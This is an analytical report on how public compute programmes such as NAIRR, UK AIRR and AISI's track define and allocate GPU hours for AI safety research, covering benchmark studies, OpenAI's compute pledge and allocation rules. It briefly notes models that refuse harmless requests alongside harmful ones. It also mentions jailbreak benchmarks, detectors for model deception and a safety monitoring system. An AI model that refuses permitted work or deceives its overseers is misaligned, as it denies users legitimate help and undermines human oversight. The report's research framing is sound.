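Whether a NAIRR project counts as safety research can depend on which list is used. Drexel University's *Drexel Researchers Selected for Federal AI Research Pilot Program* describes work on brain-inspired algorithms to improve the transparency and oversight of language models, which would probably qualify under all three lists. The project in Vanderbilt's *Novel approach to safeguard patient data* (2024) fits the NAIRR call and the bill, which both name privacy, but it fits nothing on AISI's list.

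Virginia Tech (2024) announced an award for "Trustworthy QA", a project to improve complex reasoning in large language models. The project meets NAIRR's aim of greater accuracy, and it might pass the bill's test if "trustworthiness" includes getting answers right. AISI would have little reason to count it as safety research, since companies also sell better reasoning.

"Lake-GPT: Building a Foundation Model for Aquatic Sciences" (Sanghani Center, *Virginia Tech faculty receive National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Pilot awards*, 2024) matches none of NAIRR's five aims or AISI's areas, though it could count as public-interest work under the bill. It was still among the first 35 projects to get NAIRR compute, because the call let officials consider other subjects secondarily. The U.S. Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*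 (2024) also mentions mapping permafrost and identifying crop pests.

The bill's "primary focus" test would be hard to apply to projects that mix safety with other research. Nussbaum (2026), in *Dr. Ahmed Imteaj Awarded NSF NAIRR Pilot Grant*, describes a 10,000-GPU-hour award for work on models that handle both images and text. The project aims to defend these models against attacks and reduce their hallucinations, or invented content. A reviewer who counted only the defence as safety would have to decide whether it was the main part of the project. Counting half the hours as safety research would be fairer, but the bill doesn't provide for that.

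### An attempt to settle it with data

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to use measurements instead of arguments to decide what counts as safety. They asked whether models do better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. If so, a company could train a larger model and use its higher safety score to present ordinary capability gains as safety research, the practice the title refers to.

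Ren and colleagues took 26 chat models and combined their results on 12 capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and medical knowledge, into one score. They weighted the results using principal component analysis, which finds the combination of results along which the models differ most. The score captured about 71% of the variation between the models. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe on that benchmark.

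| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts, a task used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
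| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues classed correlations below 40% as low. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability.

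The result could depend on the formula as well as the subject. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 99% of the time and always reports 99%. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds to the calibration error the chance of being right times the chance of being wrong. That term is 0.24 for the first model and about 0.01 for the second, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated even though the two are equally calibrated. Across language models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

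The study is a good warning against trusting labels, but it can't be used to decide which projects deserve compute, because it compared benchmarks rather than projects. A researcher who makes a given model more truthful has achieved something even if larger models also become more truthful. Ren and colleagues considered requiring researchers to hold the model constant, but thought people would ignore the rule, as they had ignored similar ones before. They also left out transparency research because it lacked established benchmarks, so their results have little bearing on interpretability.

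Readers raised other objections under the team's summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. One argued that the correlations describe past models. Newer models in that group may be both more capable and safer because their developers had more safety methods to use. Anyone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with extra safety training. A member of the team agreed that the correlations don't prove a causal link and might not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical starting point for judging which problems will remain as models improve.

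The evidence from later studies, which cover newer models, is less clear. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose harmful actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It took its capability scores from LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the answer they prefer. Ren and colleagues had classed the same leaderboard, under its earlier name, as a test of alignment.

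In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing often ranked the models differently. Sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than covering the same concept did. Refusal was one clear exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, as designers of tests for excessive caution had expected. Desai and colleagues add that weak agreement may reflect the range of things "safety" covers and doesn't prove that the tests are bad. The study took about 1,050 GPU hours, roughly a tenth of an entry-level AIRR award, so funders could repeat it.

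Tests of AI agents have the same problem. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three benchmarks. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B scored as the safest on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. The same model came last at recognising harmless behaviour in records of other agents' actions, getting only 4% of those cases right. On AgentHarm, a failed attempt at harm also counts as safe, so a less capable model can score well.

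A funder therefore can't rely on a benchmark's name to tell whether a project is about safety. Someone still has to read the proposal and ask what the researchers would learn.

### Research that also makes models better

Interpretability is the hardest case, because the same discovery can help both an auditor and a product team. The Alignment Project, an international fund of over £15 million for alignment and control research, values interpretability for detecting hidden deception and for changing a model's behaviour directly. USC's *Mechanistically-Aware Decoding for Ensuring Factuality During Retrieval Augmented Generation* proposes using findings about a model's internal mechanisms to stop it from inventing claims when it summarises documents. Microsoft's *AFMR Model Advancement* category includes a Stanford project that aims to make language models both easier to interpret and more efficient,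 with less data and smaller models.

If public money should go to work that companies neglect, commercial value weakens the case for favouring these projects. A company that sells document summaries would gain from a method like USC's and might well pay for it. If the worry is that AI is advancing too fast, publishing the method has a drawback as well as a benefit. But if the aim is to get as much value as possible from public compute, it is an advantage that one project has both safety and commercial value.

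Ren and colleagues ask whether research improves safety more than it improves everything else. This test works better for individual projects than for a whole field. A way to detect lies from a model's internal activity probably helps auditors more than it raises the model's exam scores, whereas a way to get the same performance from a smaller model mostly saves money. Both might count as interpretability, so a rule that favours every interpretability project would treat them alike. Excluding anything with commercial value would rule out the lie detector too if a bank wanted to buy it.

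Foundational research is also hard to classify because the researchers may have no safety aim to declare. When the NSF announced its grant for NDIF, the service for studying large open models, the agency's director said that how chatbots operate was "yet to be fully understood". That was a good scientific reason to fund it, and safety researchers now use the results. But a reviewer looking for a stated safety goal might have ranked NDIF below a weaker project that had one.

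Searching for keywords would make this worse. NSF's *Semantic Focusing*, a $763,741 award, has the phrase "Human-Model Alignment" in its title. Its abstract begins with the question of how people derive meaning from sentences, and suggests that language models could help answer it if they processed language more as humans do. "Alignment" there means similarity to human language processing, whereas in AI safety it usually means doing what people intend. The project may well be useful for safety, but the word "alignment" in its title isn't evidence of that.

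To favour research aimed at understanding models, a programme should list it as a separate category and judge proposals by what they would explain. Asking these researchers to invent a safety benefit would mainly reward persuasive writing.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent

A definition matters most when someone promises a fixed share of compute. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to safety research. It set up a team called Superalignment to do the work and disbanded it less than a year later.

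About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never got close to the promised amount. Managers reviewed the team's compute budget every quarter and routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between reviews. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OODA Loop relayed a similar account from a team member. According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at 1–2%.

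The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the last reading, a team that got 1% in its first year was on schedule, so it wasn't obvious that something had gone wrong until the team was closed.

The total that a share is measured against matters just as much. OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, but its total kept growing. If the total had grown fivefold, the full 20% would be 4% of the new total, and a quarter of that each year would be 1%. So an outsider who hears that the team got 1–2% of OpenAI's compute can't tell how far short of the promise that fell without knowing which total the figure refers to.

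"Safety compute" can also mean compute used for monitoring rather than research. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a system to monitor its riskiest work, which adds about 20% to the compute used by whatever it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If it covered a tenth of the company's work, it would use about 2% of total compute. Monitoring may prevent serious accidents, but it is part of operating safely and doesn't necessarily produce findings that others can use. A company that defines safety research loosely could count it towards a research pledge.

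Outsiders can check a promised share only if they know the total it refers to, the period it covers, what counts towards it and how much compute each project used. The CREATE AI Act is clear about the first two, because its percentage applies to NAIRR's annual allotment. But the bill describes that percentage only as "significant", and its public-interest clause lets almost anything count. It requires public annual reports on NAIRR's performance but doesn't specify that they must include the percentage. AISI's statement that it has priority access to over £1.5 billion of compute is no easier to check, because it gives the value of the machines rather than the hours its staff may use.

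Officials also have to say whether they are measuring safety's share by projects or by GPU hours. If a programme gives 30 safety projects 1,000 GPU hours each and 70 other projects 10,000 each, safety makes up 30% of the projects but only about 4% of the hours. Officials would probably use the 30% figure in a press release.

The NAIRR Pilot has already promised to publish the title and abstract of every project it supports, so outsiders can judge for themselves which projects are safety research and argue about the doubtful ones. If officials also published the hours each project used and a sentence on why they counted it as safety, anyone could recalculate safety research's share of the total under a stricter definition.

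### Tests that reviewers could use

The best test of whether a project counts as safety research is probably the question it would answer. In a call for interpretability proposals, Schmidt Sciences names open problems, such as the lack of a universal detector for deceptive behaviour, and lists areas it will not fund. *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026) describes a US programme with a list of 15 research challenges in interpretability, control and resistance to attack. A reviewer can compare a proposal with such a list fairly quickly. But applicants can attach a listed question to work they already planned, and Ren and colleagues think researchers have an incentive to do this when they write grant applications. Reviewers would therefore need enough expertise to judge whether the proposed experiment could answer the question. A fixed list also misses problems that nobody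 has noticed yet.

Openness is much easier to check. Officials can require researchers to publish their results, code and, where possible, models, and refuse further compute to those who don't. This rules out a good deal of commercial work, but it doesn't favour safety research, since an open study of lake water qualifies as easily as one of deception by AI models. The requirement can also exclude valuable safety research, because a team that finds a reliable way to make a model help with a biological weapon shouldn't publish the method. NAIRR's rule that all results must be publishable would not suit some of AISI's work.

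Officials could instead ask whether industry neglects the subject. A project like "Trustworthy QA" would then get lower priority, since companies are keen to improve reasoning. But reviewers can't see what companies do in private, and a neglected subject may become a product within a year. The test also doesn't single out safety research. Lake-GPT would rank fairly high, because few companies are likely to build a model of lakes.

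Combining the tests would remove some of these faults. Reviewers could use a list of safety questions to decide what qualifies, rank projects lower if companies would probably pay for them, and require publication unless the results are dangerous. Before reserving any computing hours, officials could try this method on the abstracts of NAIRR's first 35 projects, with a dozen reviewers working separately. A set-aside would be workable if the reviewers agreed on nearly all the projects, but if they split on a third, a thematic call would be better because a wrong label does less damage there.

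## Do allocation rules change what gets studied?

A rule that favours safety research can give safety projects that researchers have already planned access to compute before other projects. It can also lead researchers to propose safety work they would not otherwise have taken up. Officials control the first effect directly, but the amount of safety work that people already want to do limits it. The second effect has no such limit, but it depends on whether researchers will change direction to get GPU hours.

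### One machine under four rules

Suppose a programme has 1,000,000 GPU hours to give out. Safety researchers request 300,000, other scientists 900,000, and companies that want to train models 800,000. All the proposals are good, and the requests total 2,000,000 hours, twice the supply.

Under pro rata sharing, officials cut every request in the same proportion. Everyone gets half, so safety gets 150,000 hours.

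Under ranking priority, officials meet the safety requests in full, which takes 300,000 hours. Scientists and companies requested 1,700,000 hours in total and share the remaining 700,000, so each gets about 41% of what they requested.

A 20% set-aside reserves 200,000 hours for safety research. Safety researchers are still 100,000 hours short of their request, and they share the remaining 800,000 hours with everyone else. Unmet requests total 100,000 + 900,000 + 800,000 = 1,800,000 hours, so the 800,000 hours cover 44.4% of each. Safety researchers get another 44,444 hours, for a total of about 244,000.

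Officials can also give favoured projects extra weight. XSEDE, a network of US supercomputers that the NSF funded until 2022, did this for projects with NSF grants. Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, print its formula. Without a term that protects small awards, it is:

Award = (1 − G) × (Rn + F × Ro)

Rn is the part of a project's approved hours that NSF funding supports, and Ro is the rest. F is the priority factor, and G is the overall cut, which officials adjust until the awards fit the supply. If a programme used the same formula for safety, with F set at one half, the bracket would add up to 300,000 + 850,000 = 1,150,000 hours. (1 − G) would then be about 0.87, so safety would get 87% of its request, twice the proportion other research gets.

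| Rule | Safety | Other science | Company training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata | 150,000 | 450,000 | 400,000 |
| Ranking priority | 300,000 | 370,588 | 329,412 |
| 20% set-aside | 244,444 | 400,000 | 355,556 |
| Double weight | 260,870 | 391,304 | 347,826 |

If the machine had 2,500,000 hours, everyone would get all the hours they asked for and ranking priority would change nothing. With 2,000,000 hours, supply would match demand, but a one-fifth set-aside would reserve 400,000 hours for safety researchers, who would use only 300,000. If officials refused to release the rest, 100,000 hours would go unused while scientists and companies went short by the same amount.

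In all these cases officials are choosing among existing projects, since safety researchers never ask for more than 300,000 hours. Even the increase from 150,000 to 300,000 hours adds to the world's safety research only if the researchers couldn't have found the extra hours elsewhere. Boudou and McKeon cite a study in which winning a US medical research grant raised scientists' output only slightly, apparently because unsuccessful applicants found other money. Boudou and McKeon think large computing jobs have fewer alternative sources of computing. That is probably true of a project that needs hundreds of chips at once, but less so of one that needs four.

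### When scientists call their work safety

Now suppose some of the scientists describe 200,000 hours of their requests as safety research without changing their plans. Officials then see 500,000 hours of safety requests, of which only 300,000 are for actual safety research.

Under the set-aside, the 200,000 reserved hours cover 40% of the labelled requests. Real safety projects get 120,000 and the relabelled ones get 80,000. The shared pool then covers 44.4% of the 180,000 hours that the real safety projects still lack, which adds 80,000. Their total falls from about 244,000 to 200,000. The scientists who relabelled gain all the hours that the real safety projects lose. Companies and the other scientists get what they got before, so they have no reason to complain.

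Under ranking priority, officials grant all 500,000 hours requested for projects labelled as safety research, so real safety projects keep their 300,000. The other 500,000 hours must cover requests for 1,500,000, so everyone else gets a third of what they requested. The companies' total drops from about 329,000 hours to 267,000, and the scientists who described their work honestly lose about 55,000.

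Ranking priority therefore protects real safety work better, but only while the labelled requests don't exceed the machine's capacity. If all the scientists relabelled their projects as safety research, priority requests would total 1,200,000 hours and real safety projects would get 250,000. If the companies did the same, everyone would have priority and real safety projects would get 150,000 hours, the same as with no rule.

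Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* describes a cluster where about 150 researchers at the institute shared thousands of chips and requested two to three times as many as were free. Users could mark their jobs as high priority, and eventually every job that ran was marked that way. Some ran empty jobs to hold chips they might want later. Ai2 then tried giving important projects their own chips, but these sat idle whenever a team had nothing ready to run. Finally, managers gave each project a budget of GPU time in advance, and the scheduler used those budgets to decide whose job ran next.

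A public programme could copy this by giving each field an annual compute budget, so that safety researchers could use their hours when they were ready and others could use the chips in the meantime. But Ai2's managers know their own staff, while public officials would have to decide which applications from strangers belong in the safety budget.

Applicants can also ask for more compute than they need, which gets them a larger share when it is divided pro rata. To counter this, XSEDE had a committee estimate how much each project needed without telling its members how much was available. On average, the committee recommended about two-thirds of what applicants had requested. A similar committee could check whether projects are correctly labeled as safety research, though that is harder to judge than how long a simulation takes.

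### The price of a change of direction

The most detailed evidence on whether funders can cause new projects comes from medicine. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which mostly funds topics that scientists propose themselves but also issues calls for proposals on specific topics. Each call in the study set aside roughly $2–3 million for a fairly narrow topic, such as opioid abuse therapy or brain tumours in children (Myers 2019, *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*).

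Myers studied how scientists weigh the money in a funding call against the difficulty of changing their research. Software scored how similar each scientist's past papers were to each call, giving more weight to rare topics that appeared in both. Scientists applied in only about one in 1,800 of the over 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call. Myers then estimated how the chance of applying rose with similarity and with money, accounting for the number of competitors a scientist would expect.

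In versions of the model that measured closeness and money on the same scale, a typical increase in closeness raised the chance of applying three to six times as much as a typical increase in money did. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) shows that being in the closest 1% of scientists had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

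Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an early version of the study, which found that getting a scientist to shift their research by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small shift. In one of Myers's examples, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, and one standard deviation is about the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. To change their research by 30%, scientists would expect roughly $4 million, which is more than the NIH gives under any of its common grants.

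Myers also measured how winning a grant affected scientists' later work. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the call's topic. Both effects faded after four to five years. The calls therefore caused a temporary increase in research on their topics, but they mainly attracted people who already worked on similar subjects.

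Targeted calls may still be a good idea. Myers found that they may attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the extra cost. A safety call might likewise be worthwhile even if it led nobody to switch to safety research, provided good safety researchers applied.

The dollar figures probably overstate what it would cost to move an AI researcher into safety. A piece of biomedical equipment often costs over $100,000 and may be useless for another topic, whereas an AI researcher can use the same chips to study chemistry and then deception. NIH staff also said they used these calls to fill gaps that scientists had left, so part of the price may reflect how unpopular those subjects were.

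GPU hours are a weaker inducement than cash because they can't pay a salary. The UK's open access call offered between 50,000 and 1,400,000 GPU hours per project, according to UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*. At the rental price of $1.85 per chip-hour that Khandelwal and colleagues used, those awards were worth between about $90,000 and $2.6 million. A 50,000-hour award would probably persuade a researcher to try a safety experiment they were already curious about, but few people would rebuild a research group around one.

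Changing the terms of a grant has even less effect. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) reports a survey of professors across the United States, who said how they would change their work if they received a hypothetical grant whose size and length varied at random. Realistic changes of 15–30% in these terms altered the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. No grant design made professors more inclined to work on accuracy or reliability, so longer awards may not lead to more careful checks of AI models. Myers and Tham concluded that the terms of a grant matter more for who applies than for what the winners do. The grants were hypothetical, though, and real ones might have larger effects.

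The NAIRR Pilot's first call, which prioritized safety, was especially unlikely to prompt new projects. Applicants were judged on their readiness and expected to finish within six months, which suited teams that already had a plan. Even if many of the awards went to safety projects, that can't show that the theme brought anyone into the field.

### What researchers do with more compute

Boudou and McKeon used XSEDE's shortages to examine what happens when researchers get more of the compute they need. Their study covers 711 projects, mostly in natural science and engineering, and compares those with the same approved hours, field and starting year. Among such projects, the share of approved time each one received depended largely on how busy the machines were, which had nothing to do with the project's quality.

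Projects that received a ten-point larger share of the hours they needed, say 90% instead of 80%, produced about 15% more papers. This difference is surprisingly large, because going from 80% to 90% adds only 12.5% more hours. When Boudou and McKeon measured the number of hours instead of the share, 10% more hours went with about 6% more papers, which is more plausible.

Researchers who received a ten-point larger share also studied topics that were about 5% less popular among other XSEDE users, and their papers covered a wider range of subjects. Their most exploratory papers differed more from the researchers' past work. Average citations and journal quality did not clearly change, but each project's least-cited paper received fewer citations.

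This could mean that more compute gives researchers new ideas. But Boudou and McKeon acknowledge that their subjects may already have had a list of planned projects and got further down it when they had more hours. In that case, the extra compute only showed which projects they had ranked lowest. Either way, pro rata sharing is less neutral than it looks, because a safety team that gets half the hours it requested will probably keep the experiment most likely to work and drop the unusual one.

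Other studies of supercomputers measure research output and provide little evidence about topics. *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities* (Apon and Ngo, 2014) found that having its own supercomputer made a university's research more efficient in chemistry, physics, civil engineering and, surprisingly, history, but not in computer science. That was before most computer scientists needed large numbers of GPUs. *Powering Innovation* (Wang, Quang Huynh and Tang, 2026) compared changes over time at universities with and without supercomputers and found that access significantly improved the efficiency of innovation. The University of Arkansas' *Supercomputers Increase Research Competitiveness* links steady investment in supercomputers to success in winning NSF funding, though ambitious universities may simply be more likely both to invest in supercomputers and to win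 funding.

Chen and colleagues found that compute only weakly predicts which AI papers become influential. Hao and colleagues add that citations are more closely associated with total processing power than with the number of GPUs. An official who gives a safety team more compute hours can expect more papers, and perhaps more adventurous ones, but not necessarily more influential ones.

### The choice of chips

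A government also influences research through the kind of machine it buys. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argued that an idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good.

Her main example is the neural network, the basis of today's AI. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time handled the arithmetic badly because they had to pass data through a single narrow channel, so networks with many layers were impractical to train. The popular programming languages LISP and Prolog also suited a rival approach based on logical rules. In the 2000s researchers began to train neural networks on GPUs, which manufacturers had developed for video games and animation. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did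 the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

GPUs can now hold back research ideas that run poorly on them. Capsule networks, which were meant to recognise an object from any angle, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that chips designed around transformers might similarly lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, in which a language model refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word.

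Hooker admits that it is hard to test how an idea would have fared on different hardware. Capsule networks might have failed anyway. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can influence hardware too, because writing software for new kinds of chip before they are common gives manufacturers a reason to make them.

Reliance on GPUs is a minor problem for safety research as a whole, because most of it examines the models people use, which run on GPUs. It matters more to a researcher who wants to build a different kind of AI that is easier to understand, for example by removing most of a network's connections so that the rest are easier to trace. Hooker noted in 2020 that hardware gave little benefit from removing connections in an irregular pattern, so the smaller network might take as long to run as the full one. Priority access would move this researcher up the queue for a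 machine that doesn't suit the work. Buying a small amount of unusual hardware would help more, and could lead to projects that no allocation rule would produce.

### Size, length and who may lead

Ordinary eligibility requirements can exclude safety projects even when no rule mentions safety. These requirements mostly select among existing projects, though some also lead applicants to change their plans.

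UKRI's call, for example, has a minimum size of 50,000 hours. The first Gemma Scope, at around 40,000 hours, and the twenty versions of a billion-parameter model, at about 35,000, both fall short of that but are too big for the 10,000-hour Gateway route. A team in that gap has to shrink its project, split it up or find a use for hours it didn't want, which would lead to new research, but not the kind anyone intended.

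The maximum of 1,400,000 hours excludes much less. It would be enough to train GPT-3 about seven times. The only safety work it clearly rules out is training models nearly as large as the leading companies' own, for instance to see whether a dangerous behaviour appears only at that scale.

Time limits affect a different group, projects that run long or start slowly. NAIRR's six-month limit would cover the median project in Hao and colleagues' survey, but it would not suit a team that wants to test each new version of a model for two years, or one that must wait months for ethics approval before it can study how chatbots influence people. UKRI allowed six or 12 months but wouldn't accept a significantly delayed start, which put teams that still had to hire someone at a disadvantage.

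NAIRR's openness rule excludes work that is too dangerous to publish, and it also hinders outside evaluators who examine a company's unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement. These evaluators could hardly describe their work properly in an application, because the NAIRR Pilot told applicants to leave out proprietary information. Researchers who expected to produce commercially valuable intellectual property had to approach the computing providers directly, which could affect a start-up selling interpretability tools or an auditor who wants to keep its test questions secret so that developers can't train models to pass them.

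Rules about who may lead a project matter more in a young field. For academic projects, UKRI required a lead at lecturer level or equivalent. Research software engineers could qualify, but a PhD student who wanted to study deceptive models had to find someone eligible to lead the project. NAIRR accepted only researchers based in the United States, so a safety group in Britain couldn't apply there when AIRR had no suitable call.

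UKRI's reviewers also considered whether applicants had used GPUs before and needed to scale up. This is a sensible way to avoid waste, but it favours engineers. A psychologist who wants to study manipulation by chatbots, or a mathematician who wants to test a theory of how models learn, would look weak on that criterion. Yet they may be the people most likely to start new kinds of safety research.

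The UKRI call offered compute but no money. A professor with a grant can assign a student to the project, but a small nonprofit may have nobody to run the experiments. The lack of money most hinders work that needs a lot of engineering, such as building a tool that other interpretability researchers can share. To bring about new safety projects, a programme could add a year's pay for one engineer to each award. At the $6,000 a month assumed earlier, this would add $72,000 per award, nearly doubling the cost of the smallest UKRI award and adding about 3% to the largest.

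## What does reserving compute for safety cost other users? The United Kingdom

In Britain, the government employs the safety researchers who have priority access to public compute. Ministers promised them first use of two new supercomputers before either was running. Whether this disadvantages other users depends on how many GPU hours the government's researchers take and whether anyone else had a good use for those hours.

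### First use of two unfinished machines

The promise dates from November 2023, when the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In the UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*, ministers tripled the budget for AIRR to £300 million and promised the Frontier AI Taskforce priority access to AIRR. The Taskforce, which soon became AISI, was a government team that studied dangers from the most advanced models, such as helping people build bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks.

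Ministers planned for other users from the start. They mentioned drug discovery and clean energy in the same announcement, and expected Dawn, the Cambridge supercomputer, to be used for fusion, healthcare and climate modelling.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) tasked AISI with testing advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research and sharing what it learned. Sharing information needs hardly any compute, and tests of closed models run mostly on the companies' own chips. AISI therefore probably needs public chips mainly to run open models and to do research that involves training or altering a model.

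Ministers wanted both machines running from summer 2024, but they took longer than expected. According to Alam (2025), the first phase of Isambard-AI arrived in March 2024 with only 168 chips. The full machine formally launched in July 2025. Running constantly, 168 chips provide about 1.5 million GPU hours a year, roughly the most a single project could request in the 2026 open access call. So for more than a year, AISI had priority on a Bristol machine that one large project could have filled. The other machine, Dawn, had over 1,000 Intel chips.

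### From the front of the queue to a separate track

The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* changed the arrangement in July 2025 by guaranteeing dedicated capacity to both AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, the government's fund for British AI companies. Each body decides how to use its hours. AISI's hours are for testing models, attacking them to find weaknesses and analysing the risks of the most advanced systems.

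A dedicated track can take more compute from other users than priority in the queue does. Suppose AISI needs 1,000 chips for testing in the two weeks before a company releases a model, then 200 chips for the next six weeks. With a dedicated track of 500 chips, AISI would be 500 short during the tests and leave 300 idle afterwards, or about 302,000 GPU hours that other users could have had. If AISI had priority over the whole machine instead, it would take an extra 168,000 GPU hours from other users during the tests but leave them the 302,000 afterwards, so both would be better off.

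AISI has some reasons to prefer its own chips, though. The Roadmap calls for reliable compute in "trusted environments", and a team testing whether a model can help to make a bioweapon would not want to share a server with strangers. Clearing and securing the chips each time the user changed would be slow. Staff can also plan a long experiment more easily if nobody else's deadline can interrupt it. The Roadmap includes no rule for lending out AISI's unused hours, so other users can't tell whether they get them.

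Users other than AISI have two main ways to access AIRR. A general-use track offers short projects and an easier application, and is meant to attract newcomers from universities, companies and public bodies. A track for "mission-driven" science offers longer access through calls for proposals on specified subjects. The government also plans to reserve part of AIRR for new kinds of chips and software, so AISI's track is one of several claims that officials will meet before they share out the rest.

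Five principles guide the allocation. Officials are to back national priorities, prefer big programmes to small ones, decide quickly and respond to emergencies. The fifth principle, "Inclusivity, but not equality", means that anyone may apply but officials won't spread the hours thinly. They will favour projects centred on AI that have credible plans and clear outcomes. The government complained that the old system aimed to keep the machines busy, regardless of the results.

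A biologist who objects to AISI's track therefore can't accuse the government of breaking a neutral rule, because it has openly given up on equal shares. These principles may also work against safety researchers outside AISI, because a small study of how one model stores facts is hardly a big bet, and exploratory interpretability research rarely has a clear outcome in advance.

### What outside researchers could apply for

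AIRR's larger calls for researchers show which subjects officials wanted to favour once the full machine was ready.

| Call | Subjects | GPU hours per project |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI launch, June 2025 | Fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials, defence and national security | Not stated |
| Innovator, November 2025 | AI research and innovation generally | 50,000–150,000 |
| AI for Science, November 2025 | Materials, fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technology, AI-driven discovery | 200,000–1,000,000 |
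| Open access, 2026 | The same six scientific areas | 50,000–1,400,000 |

None of these four calls named AI safety, although "safer AI" is one of the programme's official objectives, according to the notice for its evaluation on Contracts Finder (2025).

Safety researchers could still apply if their work fitted another heading. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) was probably the best fit, since interpretability is fundamental AI research and a study of AI-assisted cyberattacks concerns national security. But officials especially wanted research on embodied AI, which mostly means robots. They accepted applications only from universities and public research organisations, which ruled out nonprofit safety groups. They also closed the call a week after announcing it, so a team without a proposal already prepared had little chance.

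Charities could apply to the AI for Science call. UKRI's notice described the call's AI-driven discovery area as covering new models and virtual systems that would automate more of the scientific work. Research explaining what a protein model had learned about biology might have fitted that description, but research on whether a chatbot deceives its users would have been harder to fit.

The Innovator route was the most open to ordinary safety research. Startup Mag reports that reviewers considered whether a project in any field could advance AI research and innovation, although officials were particularly interested in the government's missions, such as economic growth and modernising the health service. In 2026 UKRI moved the work this route had covered into the open access call, under "AI for scientific discovery". That area includes new algorithms and software tools, so an interpretability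 team could describe its method as a tool for scientists. The team would then be presenting safety research as ordinary science, the reverse of the relabelling that a safety set-aside encourages.

Priority for safety in Britain has therefore meant priority for AISI. Independent researchers could use the smaller Gateway route or enter these calls on the same terms as everyone else. AISI controls its own track, so it may pass some of its hours to outsiders, but the Roadmap doesn't require it to.

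This arrangement satisfies only part of the case for putting safety first. AISI is independent of the AI companies, and its founding document committed it to research that universities and companies neglect. But when the Roadmap appeared, AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit belonged to the same government department, and the unit had agreed partnerships with the AI companies Anthropic and Cohere to gain the UK a "stake" in advanced AI. This is a reason to want academics who can repeat AISI's experiments on chips that AISI doesn't control, though it is not evidence that AISI is lenient with anyone.

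### Who loses in the lottery

When there are too few GPU hours for every project, AIRR uses a partial lottery that serves top-tier projects first to decide which projects go without. The Innovator route used this lottery after two experts had reviewed each proposal. A winning team that was new to AIRR had to prove itself during the first month, for example by using at least 10,000 GPU hours, before UKRI released the rest of the team's allocation.

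For the open access call, UKRI kept the tiers but had applicants review one another. Each applicant received up to five proposals to score, and UKRI rejected the application of anyone who missed the scoring deadline. To stop applicants from marking down their rivals, UKRI divided them into pools, each with its own budget of hours, and had them score only proposals from a different pool.

Suppose a call offers 8 million GPU hours, and top-tier projects request 5 million while middle-tier projects request 12 million. The top-tier projects get all their hours, and the remaining 3 million cover a quarter of the middle-tier requests. If officials hold back 1 million hours for AISI before the call opens, the top-tier projects still get all their hours, but only 2 million are left for the middle tier. A typical middle-tier project's chance of getting hours falls from one in four to one in six.

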